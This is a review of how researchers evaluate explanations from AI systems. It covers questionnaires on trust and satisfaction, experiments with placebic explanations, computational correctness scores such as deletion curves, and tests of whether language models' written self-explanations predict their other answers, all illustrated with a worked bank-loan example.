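|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | **.87** | | | | |
| Understandability | .99 | **.84** | | | |
| Trust | .95 | .97 | **.84** | | |
| Decision support | .93 | .95 | .96 | **.86** | |
| Mental effort | .35 | .33 | .33 | .32 | **.89** |

A second test, the *heterotrait–monotrait ratio*, gave almost the same result. It divides the average correlation between items from two different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. If items about satisfaction correlate with items about understandability at .72, and items within each scale correlate at about .73, the ratio is .99. Researchers usually want a ratio below .85 or .90 before they treat two scales as distinct. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other constructs.

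The design may have exaggerated the overlap. Participants rated which of the two explanations was better in each respect, so anyone who strongly preferred the written account had a reason to favour it on every scale. The analysis also pooled 996 ratings, six from each person, so each person's rating habits counted six times. The scales might overlap less if participants rated one explanation at a time. A researcher who uses several scales needs to check that they measure different things before reporting that an explanation improved both trust and understanding, because it may have improved only one thing.

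The participants strongly preferred the written accounts, including on a scale with an item about which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. But the researchers had designed these accounts to follow how people judge reviews, and explicitly did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The accounts may still have been accurate, but the ratings could not show that. Participants could judge how clear an account was, but not whether it matched what had happened inside the AI.

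### Scales for trust

Trust questionnaires have the additional problem that a high score is not always good. A loan officer who trusts a faulty model completely will approve its mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure trust repeatedly and check whether it changes in the right direction, for example after the AI makes an error. They found that existing scales treated trust as a fixed state, measured once at the end of an experiment.

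One of the most widely used trust questionnaires is a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Its statements include "I can trust the system" and "The system is deceptive". Hoffman and colleagues object that four of the statements, about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness, seem to mean the same thing. They also question what it means for a machine to have integrity. Yet they were inclined to add the wariness statement to their own recommended scale, because the questions they had taken from a cruise control study included nothing like it.

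Some of those other questions are hard to answer because they ask about two things at once. One asks for a single answer on whether a tool is reliable and safe. An officer who finds that the bank's model gives the same applicant the same score every time, but considers it unfair to young people, would not know which number to circle.

Hoffman and colleagues also write that trust scales whose validity has been analysed had high Cronbach's alpha values. Alpha measures consistency between items, so this is evidence of reliability. If the four overlapping statements in Jian and colleagues' scale do measure the same thing, they raise its alpha without covering more of what trust involves.

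The relationship between trust and distrust is another difficulty. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, gave 196 people a German trust questionnaire with separate subscales for the two. The subscales correlated at −.6, which might suggest that they measure related but different attitudes. But measurement error weakens correlations, and the limit is easy to estimate:

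highest correlation one can expect = √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

The reliabilities were .729 for trust and .684 for distrust, which limits the correlation between the two subscales to about .71 in size. A correlation of −.6 is fairly close to that limit, so the subscales may capture little more than opposite ends of one attitude.

Newen and colleagues also reworded the scale, which normally refers to a system, to refer to the explanation, with statements such as "This explanation is misleading". Trusting an explanation is different from trusting the system it explains. If an explanation clearly shows an officer that the bank's model is unreliable, she should trust the explanation but not the model.

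### Why people feel that they understand

People can accurately report that they feel they understand a system and still be wrong about how it works. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, wrote out how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because people had noticed gaps in their knowledge when they tried to explain the devices.

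Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI in 2021, in an experiment summarised in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). People read explanations of single decisions, which were not enough to understand the AI as a whole, but they rated their understanding too highly, especially if they were not experts in the subject. They lowered their ratings after a test of their mental models.

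The same could happen at the bank. After reading about four decisions, Ben may feel certain that the bank compares income with debt. He would find his mistake if he considered applicants with more years in the job, but a questionnaire that asks whether he understands the model gives him no reason to consider them. More explanations might even make him surer if they all concerned applicants for whom his rule worked.

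Overconfidence would do little harm to comparisons if every explanation produced the same amount of it. Suppose that people who read either of two explanations always expect to predict 20 percentage points more of the bank's decisions than they really can. Their estimates would be too high, but would still rank the explanations correctly. The ranking goes wrong when one explanation is better at creating confidence than at creating understanding:

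| | Decisions people expect to predict | Decisions they predict | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Explanation B | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

A researcher who asked only how well people expected to do would choose explanation A.

Some features of an explanation seem to affect ratings in this way. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* describes a study by Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. A short attribution that mentioned only Anna's debt might therefore please her more than the full one. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were only weakly related to their ability to predict the AI's output.

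### Explanations with nothing in them

The most direct way to test a satisfaction questionnaire is to have people rate an explanation with no useful content. If they rate it as highly as an informative one, the questionnaire measures something other than how informative an explanation is. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the term *placebic information* for statements that sound like reasons but add nothing. They found that people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small, and suggested that people think carefully about an explanation's content only when something prompts them to.

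AI researchers later borrowed the idea. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which a system recommended healthy choices. People trusted the system more when it gave a real explanation, and a placebic explanation had the same effect.

People are not always fooled by empty explanations. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, participants who saw meaningful heatmaps of images differed in their confidence from those who saw meaningless ones. Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine. Empty explanations may be more persuasive in some settings than in others, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which conditions matter.

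Shymanski and colleagues designed an experiment to compare satisfaction with learning. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. The best age depends on how long someone will live, whether they are married and how large their pension would be. Few participants knew much about this beforehand.

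Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group received nothing else. A second also received placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run" for this person. The third received explanations that gave a reason, such as that someone who will live a long time should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help and answered a questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7.

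| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| With reasons | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read reasons made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read placebic explanations. The difference in errors between those who had read reasons and those who had read no explanations was not quite significant, but the people who had read reasons earned significantly larger bonuses. Placebic explanations were no more helpful than no explanations.

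The questionnaire did not detect this difference. People given reasons were no more satisfied with the AI than people given placebic explanations, and a further test showed that any gap between the groups was probably smaller than half a point. However, two of the three satisfaction items were about whether people had enjoyed the AI or working with it, and only one was about the explanations, so the scale measured liking more than satisfaction with the explanations.

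Other items asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases or gain useful insight. The groups did not differ significantly on these items, but Shymanski and colleagues could not rule out a difference of half a point. A larger study might find that people can tell helpful explanations from empty ones when asked about help rather than enjoyment.

People who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to make smaller errors (r = −.32), whereas satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to errors (r = −.07). The first correlation is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in errors. It may also overstate how well people knew their own understanding, because they saw their error and bonus after each test case and filled in the questionnaire after the test. Someone who had just earned a lot of money could have concluded that the explanations must have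 worked.

The explanations in the experiment taught people how to apply pension rules. The experiment did not test whether people understood how an AI reached its decisions. An empty explanation of an AI might be even harder to recognise. People who see the right pension age after each case can check whether they are improving, but Anna gets only one decision from the bank and may never learn that she misunderstood it.

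### Newer and narrower scales

The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, is one of several attempts to measure people's opinions of explanations more carefully. Its ten statements cover whether an explanation was understandable, but also whether it arrived in good time and whether users could adjust its level of detail. These are sensible things for the designer of a medical system to ask about, but including them means the total score can rise when the software gets faster, even if doctors understand its decisions no better.

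*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents another questionnaire. Participants in its study answered questions with the help of a virtual agent's explanations and rated their understanding after each scenario, so researchers can compare the ratings with performance. Hoffman and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested their scale. The 2022 paper leaves testing its questionnaire's reliability and validity across several studies to future work.

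Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI*, followed a ten-step procedure for building psychological scales. Their scale measures a narrower construct, how well people understand the inputs an explanation mentions. For example, if a bank rejects an applicant for "low character", the explanation may be accurate but mean nothing to them, whereas they would know what "low income" means.

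Rossberg and colleagues made an eight-item questionnaire for numerical inputs and a nine-item one for categories. In each questionnaire, the items form two groups, and answers within a group tend to rise and fall together. A statistical test supported this structure. When inputs are about equally useful to the model, a developer could use the scores to choose the ones that are clearer to its users.

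This is a more modest aim than measuring whether someone understands an AI, and a questionnaire is better suited to it. But understanding every input is only the first step in reading an explanation. Anna knows what "years in job" means and still misreads the −2 beside it. Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping something well enough to explain it to another person. Researchers could test the scale against that definition by asking people to explain the inputs and comparing their explanations with their scores.

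### What questionnaires measure well

Questionnaires are the right method when researchers want to know how people feel. A bank may reasonably care whether applicants find its letters clear and respectful, regardless of what they learn from them. Satisfaction may also affect whether people use a system. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that many users will adopt an AI after only a shallow explanation, so satisfaction scores might predict sales better than they predict understanding.

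Questionnaires are also suitable for measuring mental effort. In the study of fake reviews, mental effort was the only construct clearly distinct from people's general impression of the explanations. When researchers know that two explanations teach people equally well, they can use effort ratings to choose the less tiring one.

Questionnaires can also show what people want to know. Hoffman and colleagues propose a checklist for users who request an explanation, with reasons such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or why it did not decide differently. Anna would probably tick the second. The bank would then know that she wants a comparison with some other outcome, which a general explanation of how the model works would not give her.

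Open questions can reveal problems that the designers did not expect. Newen and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who saw only accuracy figures and people who also saw a coloured map of where an AI was uncertain. They could not tell from the total score what to improve, but written comments revealed that some participants were confused by the map's background colours, which contained less information than the example images beside it. The researchers suggest simplifying the colours.

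Trust ratings are more informative when researchers know which system deserves more trust. Newen and colleagues described two image classifiers to all their participants. The first was 99% accurate on one set of data but only 80% on another, while the second scored 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second better because its performance was less likely to collapse on new images, and participants rated it as significantly more trustworthy. This shows that trust ratings can follow real differences in quality, though not that people can judge an AI unaided, since participants had first read an explanation of the two accuracy figures.

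To measure understanding, researchers can combine ratings with a test. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that people who predict an AI's output also state how confident they are and explain their reasons. Ben predicted five of the seven applications correctly, or 71%. If his confidence averaged 95%, he was overconfident by 24 percentage points, which researchers could detect only by comparing his predictions with his ratings. For an applicant about to act on an explanation, knowing where they might be wrong can matter as much as how many predictions they got right.

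A questionnaire can test knowledge directly if its questions have right answers. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, participants predicted an AI's decisions, then rated whether parchment colour, word count and year of creation were each relevant to those decisions. The researchers knew which features mattered, so they could mark the answers. If the bank asked Ben the same kind of question, his answers would reveal that he had overlooked years in the job. Anna's answers would not reveal her mistake, because she knows that her years in the job mattered. To find it, the bank would have to ask her whether another year would raise or lower her score.

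## Whether computational scores predict human understanding

A developer can calculate a computational score from the explanation, and often the model, without the participants that tests and questionnaires need. This makes it possible to score thousands of explanations overnight. Such scores can replace a test of understanding only if people understand high-scoring explanations better than low-scoring ones.

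### Hundreds of scores in 41 groups

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications that each proposed a new score or a variant of an existing one. They found more than 400 scores and sorted them into 41 groups. The table shows the three groups with the most publications.

| What the scores measure | Publications |
|---|---|
| Whether the explanation matches a region or rule already known to matter | 119 |
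| How the output changes when researchers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest | 75 |
| How large the explanation is | 51 |

More than half of the 41 groups of scores come from five publications or fewer, and eight come from only one. The review left out papers that only applied an existing score, so these counts reflect how often researchers invented scores rather than how often they used them. Eighteen of the groups measure correctness directly, and three do so partly. Researchers had applied only two of the groups to explanations written in natural language.

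Few of the scores have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing an explanation's score with that of a random explanation. They also warn that a score loses its value as a test once a method has been designed around it. Many counterfactual methods search for a small change, for example, so a good score for small changes may show only that the search worked. The review did not test how well the scores agree or whether any of them predicts what people understand.

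### How deletion and insertion curves work

If an attribution is correct, changing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output most. A *deletion curve* tests this by removing inputs one at a time in order of rank. An *insertion curve* starts with an uninformative input and adds the real values in the same order. According to *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026), Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both curves for images in 2018.

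The bank's formula needs a number for every input, so a researcher who wants to remove Anna's debt has to replace it with another value, such as the average applicant's debt. Anna scores 2 points, which is 10 below average. The table shows how much of that gap remains as the researcher replaces her figures with average ones. The correct attribution ranks debt first, followed by income and years in job. The faulty one ranks income above debt.

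| Inputs replaced | Gap left, correct attribution | Gap left, faulty attribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 4 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

To summarise each curve, researchers join the points with straight lines and calculate the area underneath:

deletion score = average height of the curve ÷ starting height

The correct attribution gets 0.37 and the faulty one 0.50. A lower score is better because it means that the gap closed sooner. (The faulty attribution gives debt and years in job the same number, −2. Replacing years in job first would have made its score 0.63.)

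To compute the insertion score, the researcher starts with the average applicant's figures and replaces them with Anna's. With the correct attribution, the gap grows from 0 to 6, 8 and 10 points, and with the faulty one from 0 to 2, 8 and 10. The scores are 0.63 and 0.50, and here a higher score is better. In this example, each insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score because the bank's formula adds up its inputs. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so this relationship may not hold.

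Both scores depend only on the order in which an attribution ranks the inputs, so an attribution of −60 for debt, −2 for income and −1 for years in job would score as well as the correct one. The scores also don't reflect Anna's misreading. The correct attribution gets the best possible deletion score, but she still concludes from it that each year in her job takes away a point.

### Overlap with a known region

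When researchers know which part of an input determined the output, they can check whether the explanation highlights it. Three common formulas are:

precision = highlighted points inside the relevant region ÷ all highlighted points

recall = highlighted points inside the relevant region ÷ all points in that region

intersection over union = points in both areas ÷ points in at least one of them

Each curve in the camouflaged-curve experiment had 200 points, and the peak or valley that determined the label covered 30 of them. Suppose a heatmap highlights 30 points, of which 21 lie on the peak. Its precision and recall are both 70%. The highlighted points and the peak together cover 39 points, so the intersection over union is 21 ÷ 39, or 54%. Anyone who sets a minimum score for explanations therefore has to state which formula it applies to.

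When researchers build the data themselves, they can know which region is relevant, though a model may still reach the right answers by using something else. For photographs, they usually rely on people to mark the object. Dembinsky and colleagues object that this measures plausibility more than correctness, since a model may not use the same regions a person would. A map that correctly showed a classifier using the snow behind a husky would get a low score. They also note that highlighting the centre of every image can earn a high score.

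### Sparsity and proximity for counterfactuals

Scores for counterfactual explanations mostly measure how much would have to change. Two of the most common are:

sparsity = number of inputs changed

proximity = sum of the changes, each divided by the range of that input

Lower is better for both. Suppose that the incomes in the bank's data range from 0 to 10,000 euros, debts from 0 to 20,000 euros and years in job from 0 to 40. Each of these changes would just get Anna her loan:

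| Change | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 4,000 to 3,000 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Income from 3,000 to 3,750 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Years in job from 2 to 5 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Debt to 3,500 and income to 3,375 | 2 | 0.063 |

The change in debt has the best proximity. But if the largest debt in the data were 10,000 euros instead of 20,000, the same change would have a proximity of 0.100, the worst of the four, even though Anna and the model would be the same. The formulas also don't measure whether paying off 1,000 euros would be easier for her than getting a pay rise.

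### Why two correctness scores can disagree

Consider another bank that refuses anyone who earns less than 3,500 euros a month or owes more than 3,000. It ignores years in job. Anna fails on both counts. One explanation ranks debt first, then income, then years in job. Another ranks years in job above income, so it misses one of the two reasons for her refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0, the scores are:

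| Ranking | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, years in job | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Debt, years in job, income | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The deletion score detects the mistake because the bank keeps refusing Anna until her income is replaced. The insertion score misses it because her debt alone is enough for a refusal. Both calculations are right, but the deletion score measures whether an input is needed for the refusal, while the insertion score measures whether it is enough.

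The result also depends on the replacement value. If researchers replaced Anna's figures with zeros, removing her debt would raise her score at the first bank by 12 points and removing her income would lower it by 12. The two inputs would then be equally influential, and the attribution based on the average applicant would look wrong.

In images, this choice can reverse a ranking. Oliva and Lago-Fernández studied the *Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, which compares how well a model performs on the inputs an explanation ranks highest and on those it ranks lowest. For any percentage *k*:

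coefficient = (k ÷ 100) × (performance without the lowest k% − performance with only the lowest k%) ÷ performance with all inputs

Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly. It gets 81% right using only the top fifth of the pixels, and 36% using only the other four fifths. At *k* = 80, the coefficient is 0.8 × (81 − 36) ÷ 90 = 0.4, compared with an ideal of 0.8. The final score summarises the results for all values of *k*. An ideal explanation normally scores 1, though removing unhelpful inputs from a weak model can raise the score above 1.

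They calculated this score for five explanation methods on 100 photographs. They ran two versions of the test, one replacing the removed pixels with a single value and the other blurring them.

| Explanation method | Uniform value | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Linear Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 |
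| Gradient × Input | −0.05 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, went from best to worst. Oliva and Lago-Fernández consider blurring the fairer test. The other methods highlight scattered pixels, and replacing these pixels with a uniform value creates sharp edges that disrupt the model's predictions even when the pixels are unimportant.

But blurring may also have favoured some methods. Integrated Gradients and its linear version measure each pixel's influence relative to a starting image. If that image is all zeros, the linear version is identical to Gradient × Input. The two methods got the same score with the uniform value but different scores with blurring, so the linear version must have had another starting image with blurring, probably the blurred one. The explanation and the test would then have used the same blurred image.

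Scores based on overlap can also conflict with scores based on removal. Oliva and Lago-Fernández give examples in which they kept only the 1% of pixels that an explanation ranked highest, then checked how many were inside a box people had drawn around the object and how confident the model remained.

| Image | Method | Pixels inside the box | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutist in a blue sky | Grad-CAM | 0% | 96% |
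| Building at sunset | Grad-CAM | 91% | 4% |
| Dog on grass | Integrated Gradients | 95% | 36% |
| Dog on grass | Grad-CAM | 65% | 72% |

In the first image, Grad-CAM highlighted only sky, but the model could recognise the scene from the sky alone. In the second, it highlighted sky that happened to be inside the box but was of no use to the model. These cases are hand-picked, but the problem is wider. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports that, in a benchmark called M4, common correctness scores for attributions correlate only weakly with one another and can rank methods in contradictory ways.

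### Comparing a score with human annotations

In what they call a human-centred validation, Oliva and Lago-Fernández compared explanations with a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive, and with boxes marking objects in images. Nobody in the study read the explanations.

For film reviews, they calculated how closely the words each explanation ranked highest and lowest matched the ratings in the list. The methods with higher scores matched it better:

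| Explanation method | Score | Correlation with the word list |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | .65 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | .61 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.79 | .58 |

The fourth method they count is the linear version of Integrated Gradients, which was again identical to Gradient × Input. That leaves three distinct methods, which in random order would match the ranking one time in six. For photographs, the methods that scored best with blurring also had more of their top pixels inside the boxes (78% and 79%, against 65% for Grad-CAM). With the uniform value, however, Grad-CAM scored best despite having the fewest top pixels inside the boxes.

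The word list also shows why agreement with people's expectations is a questionable standard. The word that Integrated Gradients most consistently ranked highest was "7", probably because reviewers often give a film 7 out of 10. The word list counts "7" as neutral, so an explanation that correctly shows that the model uses the reviewer's rating gets no credit. At most, the study shows that explanations that highlight what people would expect score better under one way of removing inputs.

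### Comparing scores with people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports a study in which 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese someone was and whether a patient had heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. These five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

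They compared the ratings with sparsity, proximity and five other scores. Those five measured how close the altered case was to real data, how independent the changed inputs were of one another, whether a second model agreed with the new prediction, how much closer the altered case was to its new class than to any other, and how many of the important inputs had changed.

Across all 85 explanations, only the *trust score*, which compares distances to the new class and to the others, correlated significantly with the average rating. Its correlation was .31, which means it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all between -.1 and .1.

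The results also differed by topic. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other scores correlated negatively with several ratings, with coefficients between −.38 and −.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The researchers infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. But participants answered on a scale from 1, "Definitely Yes", to 4, "Definitely No", and they do not mention reversing it. If the scale was not reversed, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. The average ratings suggest that it was not reversed, because understandability had the lowest average, and it would be odd if people had rated understandability least favorably. Reversing the scale would change only the direction of the correlations, not their strength.

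Perhaps several scores together could predict what one cannot. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and checked the predictions on explanations that the model had not seen:

variance explained = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors from always guessing the average rating)

A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. Linear models averaged −1.25, and random forests, the best kind of model, averaged −0.47. The researchers show one case in detail, in which the models predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best forest explained 33% of the variance using three scores, but the average over all combinations of scores was 7%, and the best of 127 attempts is likely to look good partly by luck. Using more than three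 or four scores made the predictions worse.

The sample was too small to show that the scores contain no useful information. Each topic had only 25 or 30 explanations, so complex statistical models could easily fit noise rather than a real pattern. Within one topic, the study could reliably detect only correlations of .5 or more. All the explanations came from one method that already searches for small and realistic changes, so they may have varied less in the qualities the scores measure.

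Even a strong correlation would have shown only that the scores predict people's opinions of explanations. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do, and people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they can make such predictions.

### Comparing scores with what people can do

Baer and colleagues describe several earlier studies that compared correctness scores with people's performance. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Participants often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves.

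Colin and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding in 2022. Their 1,150 participants studied saliency maps together with an AI's outputs, then used the maps to predict its output for new images. Across several tasks, the correctness scores had no clear link to how accurately people predicted the outputs. In some tasks, people did worse with explanations that scored higher on correctness, possibly because those explanations were more complicated.

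Kares and colleagues compared three saliency methods using people's own ratings, tasks that tested people's understanding, and computational scores. Which method came out best depended on the measure.

These results are a reason not to choose a method by its score alone, but they do not show that correctness is unimportant. The methods' maps also differed within each study in appearance, detail and complexity, any of which could have affected people's performance. The differences in correctness were often small, so their effects might have been hard to detect.

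Other researchers have deliberately varied whether explanations are correct. Morrison and colleagues gave people correct or misleading explanations while they identified birds. The misleading ones made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people identified architectural styles, and it persisted when they later worked alone. But these experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, whereas correctness scores usually differ by degrees. They also measured how well people did the task with the AI, which depends on trust as well as understanding.

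### Changing correctness and nothing else

Baer and colleagues designed the experiment with the camouflaged curves to avoid these problems. They divided 200 participants into four groups. In one group, the heatmap covered the decisive peak or valley exactly. In the others, they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right region. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every group.

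Because guessing would give an accuracy of .5, it helps to rescale the results so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − .5) ÷ (1 − .5)

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Chance-corrected score | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .38 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .25 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .09 | 4 of 50 |
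| 55% | .525 | .05 | 2 of 48 |

With 70% overlap, three quarters of the benefit of a fully correct heatmap had disappeared. This is surprising, since most of the peak was still highlighted. It may be because a peak with one side cut off can look like a slope, and some participants did think the AI was responding to trends.

The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of 10 percentage points would matter, which amounts to two more mistakes in the 20 test trials. The results for the individual steps were:

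- From 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. This was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.
- From 85% to 70%, it fell by 8.1 points, which was statistically significant.
- From 70% to 55%, it fell by 1.9 points. This was not significant, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

They interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100% overlap. But the levelling-off below 70% is weaker evidence than it seems. People who saw heatmaps with 70% overlap were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by another 10 points unless the heatmaps systematically pushed them towards the wrong label. In an easier task, the same reduction in overlap might have lowered accuracy.

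This experiment would give a developer good reason to prefer a heatmap that scored 0.85 over one that scored 0.70. The choice between heatmaps that scored 0.70 and 0.55 would hardly matter, because almost nobody would understand either.

Participants also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, one group predicted the AI well and another stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test trials right. Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

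People who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who got at least 16 trials right with a fully correct heatmap, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Some of the other 11 may have been like Carla, who predicts the bank's decisions perfectly but gives the wrong rule. Others may have found an abstract shape hard to describe in a sentence or two.

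Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Averaged over the four groups, these ratings correlated at .65 or more with one another but at no more than .24 with accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy was stronger with fully correct heatmaps (.28 to .43) and mostly close to zero in the other groups. With 70% overlap, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmap was fully correct. The ratings were therefore least informative about understanding when the explanations were faulty, and people outside an experiment usually cannot tell whether an explanation is faulty.

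The design isolates the effect of correctness well. The researchers knew exactly which part of each curve mattered, and participants could not rely on everyday knowledge or on differences in how the heatmaps looked. To get this control, the researchers simulated an AI instead of using a real model. The simulated AI followed one simple rule and was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Real models make mistakes, and a correct explanation of a mistake may be harder to understand.

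The experiment also covered only one explanation format and one type of error. Real attributions may contain scattered errors or consistently favour certain inputs, which could be easier or harder for people to handle than a shifted heatmap. The results apply to overlap with a known region, and nobody knows whether the same thresholds would hold for deletion curves. The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the less correct heatmaps misled people or just failed to help.

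### Why correctness may still be necessary

A correct explanation can still confuse many people, so a high correctness score cannot show that anyone has understood it. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) nevertheless regard correctness and stability as necessary, but accept that they do not guarantee a useful explanation. The results with the curves fit this view. People reliably predicted badly when the score was low, but only 23 of 51 predicted well when it was perfect.

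Human judgement alone is also not enough to assess correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people looking at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation has failed. If a saliency map highlights the snow behind a husky, the model may be using the snow, or it may be using the dog while the map is wrong. People may therefore reject a model that works or keep using one that doesn't. Unlike a questionnaire, removing the snow and checking the output can help decide between the two.

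An explanation doesn't have to be correct for people to make good predictions, since they can use what they already know. Nguyen's participants succeeded despite poor heatmaps, and Ben predicts most of the bank's ordinary decisions with a false rule. But in such cases the explanation contributes little to their success. For understanding to come from the explanation, it has to contain enough true information for a reader to learn from. It may not have to be completely correct, since at least eight people still predicted 16 or more labels correctly at 85% overlap.

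This makes correctness scores most useful as a filter. A developer with hundreds of candidate explanations could discard those that score no better than a random one, then test the rest on people. Participants would not spend time on explanations they could learn nothing from, and the developer would rule out one cause of failure before the study began.

A filter can also discard useful explanations if the score doesn't measure what readers need to know. Suppose the bank had shown Anna the weights in its formula: 4 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for years in job. She would have learned that another year adds a point, which is what she got wrong. But a deletion test that removed the inputs in order of weight would start with income and give the weights a score of 0.50. That is as bad as the faulty attribution's score and worse than the 0.37 scored by the attribution that misled her.

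Oliva and Lago-Fernández found a similar pattern with a neural network trained on a public loan dataset. The raw weights from LIME, which show how the output changes with each input, scored −0.21. When they multiplied each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, the score rose to 0.57. The multiplied weights better show what set an applicant apart from the average, but someone planning to reapply may learn more from the raw weights.

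## Explanations given by language models and explanations of their parts

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers also use them to write short labels for parts of a neural network. Both kinds of explanation are easier to read than an attribution, but they can still mislead readers about the model.

### Predicting a model's other answers

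Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a test for written explanations, which they call *counterfactual simulatability*. It adapts the simulation tests that researchers use for other explanations:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation might help with.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the first model would answer each one, or marks the question as one that the explanation does not settle.
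4. Researchers put the related questions to the first model and compare its answers with the reader's.

In one example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, answered that it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The table adds three invented questions.

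| Related question | Reader expects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find bacon in Rabat? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find a cinema in Casablanca? | Cannot tell | No |

The question about the cinema doesn't count, because the explanation has no bearing on it. The other three produce two scores:

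precision = questions the model answers as the reader expected ÷ questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions the explanation settles

Precision is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two combined, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". The two questions about Casablanca share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.50. The other pairs score 0.29 and 0.33, so the average is 0.37 and generality is 0.63. An explanation that applied only to bacon in Casablanca would settle a narrower set of questions and usually have lower generality.

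Chen and colleagues tested explanations of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It did not clearly differ between explanations written before the answer and those written after. As a check, the researchers made models write explanations for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations. Plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about .02).

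As in other simulation tests, readers could get many of these predictions right by guessing or from general knowledge, so researchers also have to test people without the explanation.

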